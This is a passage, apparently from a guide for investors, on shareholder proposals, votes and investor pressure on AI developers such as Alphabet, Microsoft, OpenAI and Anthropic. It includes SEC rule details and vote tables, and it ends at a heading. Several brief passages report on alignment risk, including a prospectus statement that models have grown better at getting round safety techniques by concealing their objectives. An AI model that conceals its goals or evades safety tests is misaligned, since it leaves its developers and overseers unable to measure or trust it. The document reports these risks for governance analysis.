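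Investors can also ask a government to impose the delay on everyone. US law generally protects people who lobby together for a new rule, even one that would reduce competition. A law would also bind developers whose founders ignore shareholders.

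## Filing and voting on shareholder proposals

A shareholder whose private requests fail can file a *shareholder proposal*, which puts the request to a vote of all shareholders at the annual meeting. A US board can usually ignore the result, but it normally answers the proposal in public, and the vote shows how many other shareholders agree.

Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have all faced shareholder proposals about AI since 2023. Most of the proposals won less than a quarter of the votes. The federal rule that put them on the ballot may no longer be in force by the 2027 meetings.

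### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which describes the matters to be voted on, and a proxy card, which lets them vote without attending. Rule 14a-8 requires the company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in both. Without the rule, the shareholder would have to pay to send separate materials to the other shareholders.

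The SEC rule *Shareholder proposals* lets a shareholder file after holding at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to reach these amounts, and each may file only one proposal per meeting. They must keep the shares until the meeting, offer times to discuss the proposal with the company, and present it themselves or send a representative. If neither the shareholder nor a representative attends, and there is no good reason for the absence, the company can exclude that shareholder's proposals for the next two calendar years.

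People who bought Anthropic's shares in its November 2026 offering cannot file proposals before November 2027, and buyers in SpaceX's offering must wait until June 2027. The first votes on their proposals will probably come in 2028, though investors who held voting shares before the listings may be able to file sooner.

Alphabet's long-standing shareholders can file proposals for the 2027 meeting now, and the deadline is about 25 December 2026. The company must receive a proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement, which it filed on 24 April 2026. That proxy statement gives the exact deadline.

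The proposal and its supporting argument may not exceed 500 words, which is enough for one specific request. For example, it could request a report, due within a year and excluding trade secrets, on who can stop a release at Google DeepMind. Other shareholders can understand this request without knowing how models are trained.

### Grounds for exclusion

The rule lists 13 grounds on which a company may leave out a proposal. One covers proposals that are improper under state law, which generally gives directors the job of running the company. Proponents avoid this ground by writing "shareholders request" instead of giving an order. Another covers proposals that question a director's competence or try to remove a director, so shareholders who want a director out have to use the board election instead.

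A company is most likely to seek to exclude an alignment proposal on the ground that it concerns "ordinary business operations". SEC staff have traditionally made an exception for proposals that raise important policy questions. In January 2024 they refused to let Apple exclude a request about AI on this ground, as they had refused Amazon over its facial recognition software in 2019. Under guidance issued in February 2025, staff consider whether an issue is significant to the particular company, which should be easy to show for AI at an AI developer. Too much detail is still risky. A demand that Google DeepMind hire 200 alignment researchers would look like an attempt to manage the laboratory, while a request to explain how the board oversees alignment would not.

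A company can also exclude a proposal that it has "substantially implemented". Most developers already publish a safety framework, so they could probably exclude a proposal asking for one. The proponent should ask for whatever the framework lacks.

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked SEC staff to confirm that they would not object, and the company and the shareholder normally accepted the answer. According to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), the staff stopped judging almost all such requests for the season from October 2025 to September 2026. A company could still get a letter of no objection just by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but the staff stopped sending those letters too on 14 August 2026. Companies must still file their reasons 80 days before their final proxy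 materials and send the shareholder a copy, but the staff no longer respond.

Companies did not rush to use the opportunity to exclude shareholder proposals. *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals* (Hunter, 2026) cites a law firm's count that 66 per cent of known proposals had reached the ballot by mid-June 2026, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. Shareholders brought six federal lawsuits over exclusions, five of which ended favourably for them.

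Amazon's record is less reassuring. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. SEC staff agreed to exclude five, proponents withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. The staff's withdrawal from reviewing exclusions seems to matter most at companies that already exclude a lot. A lawsuit would cost far more than the $2,000 of shares that entitles someone to file a proposal, so small shareholders now depend on a richer ally or on the company's goodwill. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, urged companies in July to use the exclusions more, which could make it harder to get proposals to a vote in 2027.

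### The board's reply, the vote and refiling

The board can print its reasons for opposing a proposal. It must show them to the proponent at least 30 days before it files the final proxy materials, which gives the proponent time to challenge a false statement.

Large funds then consult proxy advisers, firms such as Glass Lewis and the larger ISS that study the ballots and recommend how to vote. A fund with shares in thousands of companies cannot study every proposal, so these recommendations can influence many votes. But Glass Lewis announced in 2025 that in 2027 it would stop issuing one standard set of recommendations and instead help clients apply their own policies. Proponents will then have to persuade more funds one by one.

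Companies count the votes differently. Alphabet includes abstentions in the total, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Microsoft leaves them out.

A failed proposal can return if enough shareholders supported it. Support in the most recent vote must have reached 5 per cent if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15 per cent if twice, and 25 per cent if three times or more. If support falls short, the company can exclude any proposal on substantially the same subject for about three years, whoever files it. A badly drafted alignment proposal that won 4 per cent could therefore keep better ones off the ballot until the end of the decade. Before filing, proponents should ask several large funds whether they would support the wording.

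Alphabet's shareholders have voted twice on a proposal requesting a report about the data used to train AI. It won 12.3 per cent of the vote in 2025 and 12.2 per cent in 2026. Alphabet can probably exclude it in 2027, because the rule requires 15 per cent after two votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, instead predicts that the proposal will qualify again.

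### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (SEC, 2026) argues that the rule goes beyond the powers Congress gave the agency, and that state law and companies' own governing documents should decide what goes on the ballot. The public could comment until 20 November. According to McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026), the SEC had not held its final vote by early December but could do so before the 2027 season. Shareholders must therefore follow the existing rule for now, though it may change after they file.

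The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, the ten proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot cost it $490,000, against a profit of $132 billion the year before. McRitchie, who campaigns for shareholder rights, complains that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits, and cites research in which companies' shares gained 1.3 per cent when a governance proposal passed. That is poor evidence for AI proposals, which have not been passing. Their benefit, if any, comes from the information they extract from companies and the warning they give to boards. Large investors have also objected. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Statement by CII Executive Director Glenn Davis on the SEC's Proposed Rescission* (2026) recalls that the SEC was created to protect investors after the crash of 1929.

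Abolition would leave shareholders with whatever rights each state and company allows, and boards can often change a company's bylaws without asking shareholders. Since 2025, for example, Texas has let listed companies based there accept proposals only from shareholders who own $1 million of shares or 3 per cent of the votes, and who also solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power. If SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, adopted these limits, a proponent would have to solicit Elon Musk, because all the other shareholders together have only 16 per cent of the votes.

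A shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting. But WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the company could use the votes of shareholders who had returned its proxy card to defeat it, unless they had ticked a box forbidding this. Most shareholders will probably leave the box empty. A companion SEC proposal would abolish a public notice that large investors file with the agency when they write to other shareholders about a vote.

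Companies can promise to keep accepting shareholder proposals anyway. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reports that Microsoft has agreed to do so. Investors in Alphabet, Amazon or Meta could ask for the same promise now, before any alignment proposal depends on it.

### What AI proposals have asked for

The National Legal and Policy Center (2025), a conservative advocacy group, has filed one of the most frequent AI proposals, which asks companies to report on the risks from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing AI. The table gives its results alongside those of other AI proposals at the five companies. Microsoft published its own 2025 results, and the 2026 Alphabet figures come from Alphabet's filing. Glass Lewis does not name who filed the proposals at Amazon.

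| Company and meeting | Proponent | Request | Support | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Arjuna Capital, an investment firm | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 21% | Published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024 |
| Apple, February 2024 | AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | Published short principles for responsible AI in June 2024 |
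| Amazon, 2025 | Not named | Report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 20.1% | Faced the same request in 2026, which won 18.4% |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center, for one of three AI proposals | Report on AI training data | 12.3% (the other two also failed) | Opposed the same request in 2026 |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on AI training data | 13.4% | Opposed it |
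| Microsoft, December 2025 | A group of about 60 shareholders | Report on whether its human rights checks stop customers misusing its technology | 26.3% | Put a similar request on its December 2026 ballot |
| Meta, 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on AI training data | 10.2% | Opposed it |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | SHARE, for the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada | Write oversight of AI into the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | Pointed to a risk committee it had created in October 2025 |
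| Alphabet, June 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | Replied that its AI Principles already reduce the risk |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on AI training data | 12.2% | Replied that it already oversees AI and data |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Inspire Investing | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | Replied that its sustainability reports cover water |
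| Amazon, 2026 | Not named | Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | Kept its existing arrangements |

None of these requests covered how a developer finds out whether its models deceive people, or how it would prevent a catastrophe. The other AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta concern topics such as deepfakes, discrimination and targeted advertising. The votes therefore show how shareholders respond to AI proposals in general, but are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to one about alignment.

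Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Support for the proposals refiled in 2026 changed much less than the average. The data proposal lost 0.1 percentage points at Alphabet and gained slightly at Meta, while Amazon's emissions proposal lost less than two points. The average fell between 2025 and 2026 largely because the new proposals were less popular. The bigger fall from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain this way, and an investor planning to file should not expect the 21 per cent that Microsoft's misinformation proposal won in 2023.

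It is also hard to credit the votes with what companies did afterwards. In July 2023, five months before its shareholders voted, Microsoft had already promised the White House its report on responsible AI. Apple published its principles while launching its first big set of generative AI features, when it would have had to say something about responsible AI anyway.

A lawsuit explains Alphabet's risk committee better than a shareholder proposal about AI does. In mid-2025, Alphabet agreed to set up a committee of this kind to settle a suit that shareholders had brought over its alleged breaches of competition law. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the committee as the one case in which a 2026 proposal led the company to act, although the company did so before the vote.

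On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on a human rights proposal, which covers the misuse of the company's AI and cloud services by customers such as armies. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the 56 filers own more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million the year before. The proposal has little to do with alignment, but it shows that a coalition led by a Catholic religious order can keep pressing a very large company on a hard question about AI.

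### What founder control hides

Founders' votes make proposals at Alphabet and Meta look less popular than they are among other shareholders. Suppose that insiders hold a share *i* of the votes cast, and that all of them oppose a proposal that wins a share *s*. Every vote in favour then came from outsiders, who cast 1 − *i* of the votes, so:

*Outside support = s ÷ (1 − i)*

Insiders hold Alphabet's ten-vote Class B shares, which carry 8.36 billion votes. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes in total at the 2026 meeting, so the insiders' share, *i*, is 0.676. A proposal to give every share one vote won 31.1 per cent of the total. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that the proposal won 96 per cent of the other shareholders' votes (31.1 / 0.324), assuming insiders all voted against it.

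That analysis calls its method conservative, but it assumes the largest possible opposition from insiders and so produces the highest estimate of outside support. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 52.7 per cent of Alphabet's votes, while the Class B shares as a whole carry 58.9 per cent. Excluding only the founders' votes lowers the estimate to about 79 per cent. Either way, most other shareholders wanted to end the founders' control.

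Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8 per cent of all possible votes at Meta, but the formula uses his share of the votes cast. If everyone voted, outside support for the data proposal was 10.2 ÷ 0.392, or 26 per cent. If turnout was 87 per cent, as at Alphabet, Zuckerberg had about 70 per cent of the votes cast and outside support was about 34 per cent. The vote totals that Meta must file after the meeting would narrow this range.

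| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | Support as counted | Estimate without Class B votes |
|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 31.1% | 96% |
| Report on AI training data | 12.2% | 38% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 12% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |

The correction greatly increases measured support for some AI proposals, but none reaches a majority. About seven in eight of the votes not cast by Alphabet's founders went against the audit committee request, so it would have failed even without the founders' votes against it.

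Founder control also makes refiling harder, because the thresholds count the founders' votes. If all the Class B votes at Alphabet go against a proposal, it needs about 15 per cent of the outside vote to return after its first attempt, 46 per cent after its second and 77 per cent after its third. The data proposal probably missed the second threshold, with support from more than a third of outside shareholders. An investor who files at Alphabet or Meta therefore has about two attempts at a proposal, and should use them on the request that matters most.

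### The boards' case

Boards usually reply that they already do what the proposal asks. Alphabet gave some version of this answer to each of the four AI proposals it received in 2026. The reply is sometimes fair, since a large company can publish hundreds of pages that few of its critics have read, and writing another report takes staff away from the work itself. Shareholders can check the reply against the company's existing documents. For example, if Alphabet replied that its safety framework already covers who can stop a release, they could look in the framework for the name of that body.

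Some reports could also do harm. A report on how a developer tests for deception might help competitors, and future models might learn about the tests if the report is in their training data. Most proposals allow the company to leave out confidential information, but a company that omits everything it can may publish nothing of interest.

The board's best argument was against the charter proposal. Alphabet's audit committee met thirteen times in 2025 and already has to check the accounts of a company with $403 billion of revenue. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may have worried about stretching such committees too thin, and that they rarely overrule a board unless the proponent identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. A committee of accounting experts is also an odd choice to oversee whether models deceive their developers.

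Alphabet's alternative was less convincing. Its new Risk and Compliance Committee met once in 2025, though it existed only for the last few months of the year. A better proposal would ask that committee to take responsibility for alignment, hear directly from Google DeepMind's safety researchers every quarter, and publish how often it discussed model releases. Such a proposal would address the objection about overwork and give shareholders a number to check.

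### Reports, board duties and votes against directors

Requests for reports tend to win the most support, because they cost little and leave decisions to the board. They suit alignment well, since investors still lack basic facts about it. But a company can respond with a polished statement of principles, and a proponent who asked only for "a report on AI safety" has no grounds for complaint. Proponents should therefore specify the figures they want. Even then, the board may ignore a proposal that wins a majority, and is more likely to ignore one that wins 12 per cent.

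A board duty lasts longer than a report, because it makes particular directors responsible every year. It can also have legal force. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two fatal crashes, partly because no board committee had been responsible for the safety of its aircraft. A director who has agreed in writing to oversee alignment would find it harder to claim that nobody had raised the subject. But a committee could take on the duty, receive a short presentation twice a year and change nothing. The 3.7 per cent support at Alphabet also suggests that shareholders are less willing to back this kind of request than one for a report.

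Anyone with a voting share can vote against a director without a filing, a holding period or the SEC's permission, and will still be able to if Rule 14a-8 disappears. At Alphabet, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign. John Hennessy, who chairs the committee responsible for the company's governance, won 85 per cent of the vote in 2026, but only an estimated 54 per cent excluding Class B shares. With a few more outside votes against him, campaigners could have said that most independent shareholders opposed him.

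The total does not show why shareholders opposed Hennessy, however. They may have objected to the unequal shares, his 22 years on the board or something else, and hardly any of them are likely to have been thinking about alignment. A vote over alignment therefore achieves little unless the investor publishes the reason. Ideally, the investor will also have told the company beforehand what would change that vote.

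Founders can also re-elect whomever they like, and at Anthropic they and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can together fill every seat. Directors are easier to vote out at Microsoft and Amazon, which no founder controls, but an investor would still need to win over many more shareholders. The least popular director at Microsoft's December 2025 meeting won 91.5 per cent of the vote.

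## When investors press developers to loosen safeguards

Shareholder votes on AI have changed little at the companies that faced them. Investors have influenced developers more visibly when they feared losing their own money, and they did not always ask for more caution.

### Microsoft and Altman's return to OpenAI

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, the company's investors had almost no formal power to object. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Venture funds such as Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures held claims on the profits of a business that a non-profit controlled, and the non-profit's directors had no duty to maximise those profits.

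The investors lobbied instead. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) cites sources who said on 18 November that pressure from investors and employees had made the board want Altman back. But the next day the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, so the pressure had not yet been enough to reinstate Altman.

On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI laboratory. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November, with a new board of three that included only one of the old directors.

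The staff's threat to leave probably decided the outcome, because the board would have had little left to govern without researchers. Microsoft made the threat much more credible by offering the staff a place to continue the same work together. The staff also had money at stake. Thrive had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

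Nobody publicly asked OpenAI to weaken a safety test. The investors and staff wanted Altman to return and the directors to resign, and the later review found that his dismissal had not been about safety. Still, Fan and Nguyen note that the people who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast. A board that considers removing a chief executive over a dangerous model now has to expect that a large investor might offer to hire all of the company's staff.

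### Funding tied to OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's funders then put their demands into contracts. Since 2019 the company had capped what investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Later investors had lower caps, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group led by Thrive, at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports said the money would convert into shares only if OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits and ended the non-profit's control. If it did not do so within two years, the investors could reportedly ask for their money back. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a further round of up to $40 billion. It disclosed that the round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Few safety-minded investors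 could have replaced the other $20 billion.

OpenAI had already proposed, in December 2024, to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit would own shares in the corporation but no longer control it. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. It also said the change would make the non-profit one of the best-funded charities in history. The argument about capital has some force, because a non-profit gains little from controlling a developer that can't afford to train leading models. But the company was also presenting its funders' wishes as requirements of its mission.

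Former employees and other critics urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. SoftBank still completed its investment in December. The final structure, which took effect in October 2025, removed the caps. The non-profit received 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent.

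The investors therefore won unlimited returns but did not end the non-profit's control. State officials preserved that control, and they could have gone to court if OpenAI had refused. SoftBank's deadline may have helped the officials, because OpenAI needed their agreement by the end of the year and risked losing $20 billion if it argued with them.

Whether the public lost by giving up the caps depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. As an illustration, suppose that the old caps would have let investors and employees take the first $600 billion of profits, with everything after that going to the non-profit. A 26 per cent share is worth more to the non-profit until total profits reach about $811 billion:

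*V − $600 billion = 0.26 × V, so V = $811 billion*

At $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4.4 trillion under the old arrangement but would receive $1.3 trillion under the new one. To meet the investors' condition, OpenAI removed the caps it had designed for that kind of extreme success.

The caps also gave investors who had nearly reached them good reason to prefer caution on safety, because they would gain almost nothing from further growth but could still lose everything in a disaster. Without a cap, the same investors gain from every further risk that pays off. Removing the caps probably changed very little for investors still far below them.

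### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth said the designation would bar all government contractors from using Anthropic's technology in any part of their business. Anthropic replied that he had no such authority outside defence contracts.

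Some of Anthropic's largest investors wanted to defuse its dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors also approached people they knew in the administration, hoping to avoid the designation. Several were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others said he could not be seen to give in without alienating employees and customers.

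The investors worried less about losing the Pentagon's contract than about losing other customers. The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue, which Reuters put at about $19 billion. Businesses supplied about 80 per cent of that revenue. If the designation had scared away a tenth of that business revenue, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the value of the contract.

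Other investors backed the company. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of its investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to win the company supporters, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if the dispute did not help. Claude had become the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores that week. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap, however, said he disagreed with Anthropic's position.

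Anthropic's backers also said less in public than their stakes might suggest. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, so silence may not have meant a lack of support. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to express concern about the threatened designation but did not name Anthropic.

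Anthropic kept both limits, and the government went ahead with the designation. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the prospectus still warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, and the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $1.5 trillion at the listing. Those figures don't show what the dispute cost, since nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without it.

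The episode suggests that investors have little power over a developer that does not need their money at the time. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion. Its investors, about 270 besides the largest ones, disagreed with each other, and giving in would have lost it staff and customers. Neither Reuters nor Mathews reported that any investor threatened to withhold money or chips, and most of the pressure seems to have been to reach a settlement rather than to give in. Anthropic might have behaved differently if it had been short of cash and Amazon had made its next payment depend on a deal with the Pentagon.

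Anthropic's firmness is also not evidence about alignment. Limits on use restrict what customers may do with a model, while alignment work is meant to find out whether the model works as intended. A government could use a well-aligned model to watch its citizens, and a misaligned model could cause damage even in an accounts department. Limits on use and alignment overlap when the objection to a use is that the model is unreliable, which was part of the case against autonomous weapons. As this dispute escalated in late February, Anthropic held firm on its limits on use but dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. It cited competitors' behaviour as a reason, not pressure from investors.

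### Why a listing could squeeze safety spending

Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, so pressure to loosen safeguards is likely to come through the share price rather than shareholder votes. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told McQue that the price will react if the company makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, and that investors will then have reason to press the company.

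Employees can lose a lot of money when their company's share price falls. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of shares, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' stakes, the rest of the staff average about $17 million. A 5 per cent fall in the share price would reduce the average holding by roughly $1 million to $2 million on paper. The people who test a model would share in that loss if their results delayed its release and the price fell.

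Anthropic also has to grow quickly to pay its bills. About half of its roughly $900 billion in spending commitments falls due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026). That is about $106 billion a year, more than one and a half times the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. It made an operating loss of more than half a billion dollars in that quarter. Its cash would cover the cost of one delay many times over, but repeated delays would make these payments much harder to meet.

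Research on other listed companies gives some support to this worry. In a 2005 survey of 401 US financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, about 80 per cent said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Alignment research is this kind of spending, because cutting it improves this quarter's profit and does no visible harm for some time. In a 2015 study, Shai Bernstein compared companies that went public with similar ones that filed to do so and then withdrew. The quality of innovation inside the companies that listed fell, and many of their best inventors left. Anthropic's founders have more control than those of most companies in either study. That control should protect Anthropic from some of this pressure, but not from the effect of shares on its staff.

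The way Anthropic presents itself also offers early hints of this pressure. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds as much like a normal business as possible. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing to do 90. But *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had recently found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei may well mean what he said, but his promise won't be tested until a delay becomes expensive.

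### Why caution might pay

There is also a financial argument for keeping safeguards, which is that carelessness hurts profits. *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* (Lauricella) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, who calls models acting outside their makers' control "a real investment risk". He expects them to lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. California has already sued OpenAI over a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Businesses that let a model act on their computers have good reason to prefer a careful supplier.

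Insurance is unlikely to protect shareholders from the worst losses. Anthropic's prospectus warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident, Nolan reports. Shareholders would lose much of their investment in such an incident, so they should want the company to spend money on prevention. But the public would bear any damage beyond the company's value, so shareholders have no such reason to prevent it.

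A listing also leads a company to disclose more. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that far more people will now ask Anthropic questions, and that it will answer partly to win investors' trust. Parts of the prospectus are unusually frank about alignment. In it, the company says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A private company could have kept that to itself. A listed company that hides a serious incident also risks being sued by its shareholders when the news comes out.

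Anthropic has shown that it can tell investors about a precaution that delays its work and still sell them shares. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The offering broke the record. The delay concerned security, though, and any shareholder can understand the danger of a stolen model.

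Less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic put off the release of its next model on safety grounds, and its shares jumped, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They rose again the next day, just after Amodei published another call for AI companies to slow the pace of new models. These rises count against the expectation that the market would punish caution at once.

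But a rising share price does not prove that investors valued the delay. They may have taken the delay as a sign that the new model was unusually powerful. An analyst at the investment bank Baird had also just recommended the shares, with a target price 13 per cent above the price at the time, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). The cost of a short delay is also too small to see in the share price. Suppose a 90-day delay costs $1.7 billion, the lowest estimate for losing some revenue in one quarter. Estimates of Anthropic's market value after its first day ranged from $1.3 trillion, in Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, to $1.75 trillion, in Huamani. The delay would take about 0.1 per cent off either figure, while the shares moved 13 per cent within hours on their first day. A better test would be a delay that makes Anthropic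 miss a revenue forecast while a rival sells a similar model.

Other listed public benefit corporations offer little guidance. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are far smaller and don't sell anything that could cause a catastrophe.

Each argument is probably right about a different kind of safety work. Shareholders, like customers, give a developer good reason to prevent failures that people would notice, but much less reason to study whether a future model would deceive its testers. Rolfes himself advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. So a listed developer's total safety budget could grow while the part that goes to alignment shrinks, and an investor who looks only at the total would miss it.

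### Signs of pressure and what a co-investor can do

A funding deadline tied to a change in governance is the easiest sign of this pressure to spot, provided the investor sees the contract. Anyone joining a private round should ask for every condition attached to the other investors' money, including those in side letters. If a condition requires a new charter or board by a certain date, a safety-minded co-investor can ask for the contract to list what must survive the change, such as a safety committee's power to stop a release. It can also ask for the deadline to move if a regulator has not finished its review. OpenAI's case suggests that officials may be more useful allies than other shareholders, so the investor should check before signing that its confidentiality agreement lets it speak to officials. A listed developer must publish its most important contracts, which investors can search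 for payments that depend on revenue or launch dates.

Pay can create the same pressure inside the company. A listed US company has to explain each year how it sets its top executives' bonuses, and shareholders get a non-binding vote on those executives' pay at least once every three years. If a bonus depends on releasing a model by June, a shareholder can ask the board's pay committee to tie it instead to the release passing its safety review, whenever that happens. After a panel blew off one of its aircraft in January 2024, Boeing made a similar change, basing 60 per cent of the annual bonus for executives in its commercial aircraft business on safety and quality. Ideally, an AI developer would make such a change before an accident. Companies rarely publish the targets of less senior managers, who may have more influence over a test schedule, so investors need to ask about those separately.

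Departures of safety staff are harder to interpret. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Such statements deserve attention, especially when the people making them gave up valuable shares to do so. But many of Anthropic's staff have just become rich enough to stop working, and some will leave for that reason alone.

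An investor can learn more by comparing the rate at which alignment researchers leave with the rate for all staff than by looking at individual resignations. If a developer has 200 alignment researchers and 10 per cent of its whole staff leave each year, it should expect to lose about 20 of the researchers. Losing 24 could easily be chance, but a loss of 30 or more would happen by chance only about once or twice in a hundred years. A co-investor with information rights can ask for both rates every year, and for a board committee to interview every alignment researcher who leaves. The co-investor should also ask whether leavers are free to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of their shares if they did so, and an investor could have mistaken their silence for a lack of complaints.

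## Judging whether pressure changed a developer's practice

Investors often claim credit when a developer changes a policy after they complain, but the developer might have made the change anyway because of a new law, a rival's announcement or its own engineers' advice. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the pressure, so investors have to estimate how much difference they made.

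### Six questions to ask

1. **Does the change match the request?** If shareholders ask who can stop a release and the company publishes a page of AI principles, it has not granted the request.
2. **Did the change come after the request?** The announcement may be recent, but the company may have drafted the policy before the first letter arrived.
3. **What else pushed the same way?** Laws, lawsuits, staff protests and customers' demands are the usual candidates.
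4. **Did companies that no investor approached change too?** If most of them did, the pressure probably made little difference.
5. **Did conduct change, or only disclosure?** A developer that describes its monitoring has disclosed something. A developer that monitors more of its AI agents' work has changed its conduct.
6. **Did the change last?** Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind lasted from September 2023 to February 2026, so anyone who recorded it as a success in 2024 did so too early.

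Before sending the first letter, an investor should also write down the chance that each company will make the change unprompted. If those chances average 40 per cent across ten companies, about four would be expected to change anyway, so if six change, the investor can claim credit for about two. Staff who want credit will be tempted to make their forecasts too low, so somebody outside the engagement team should make them.

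### Why success rates mislead

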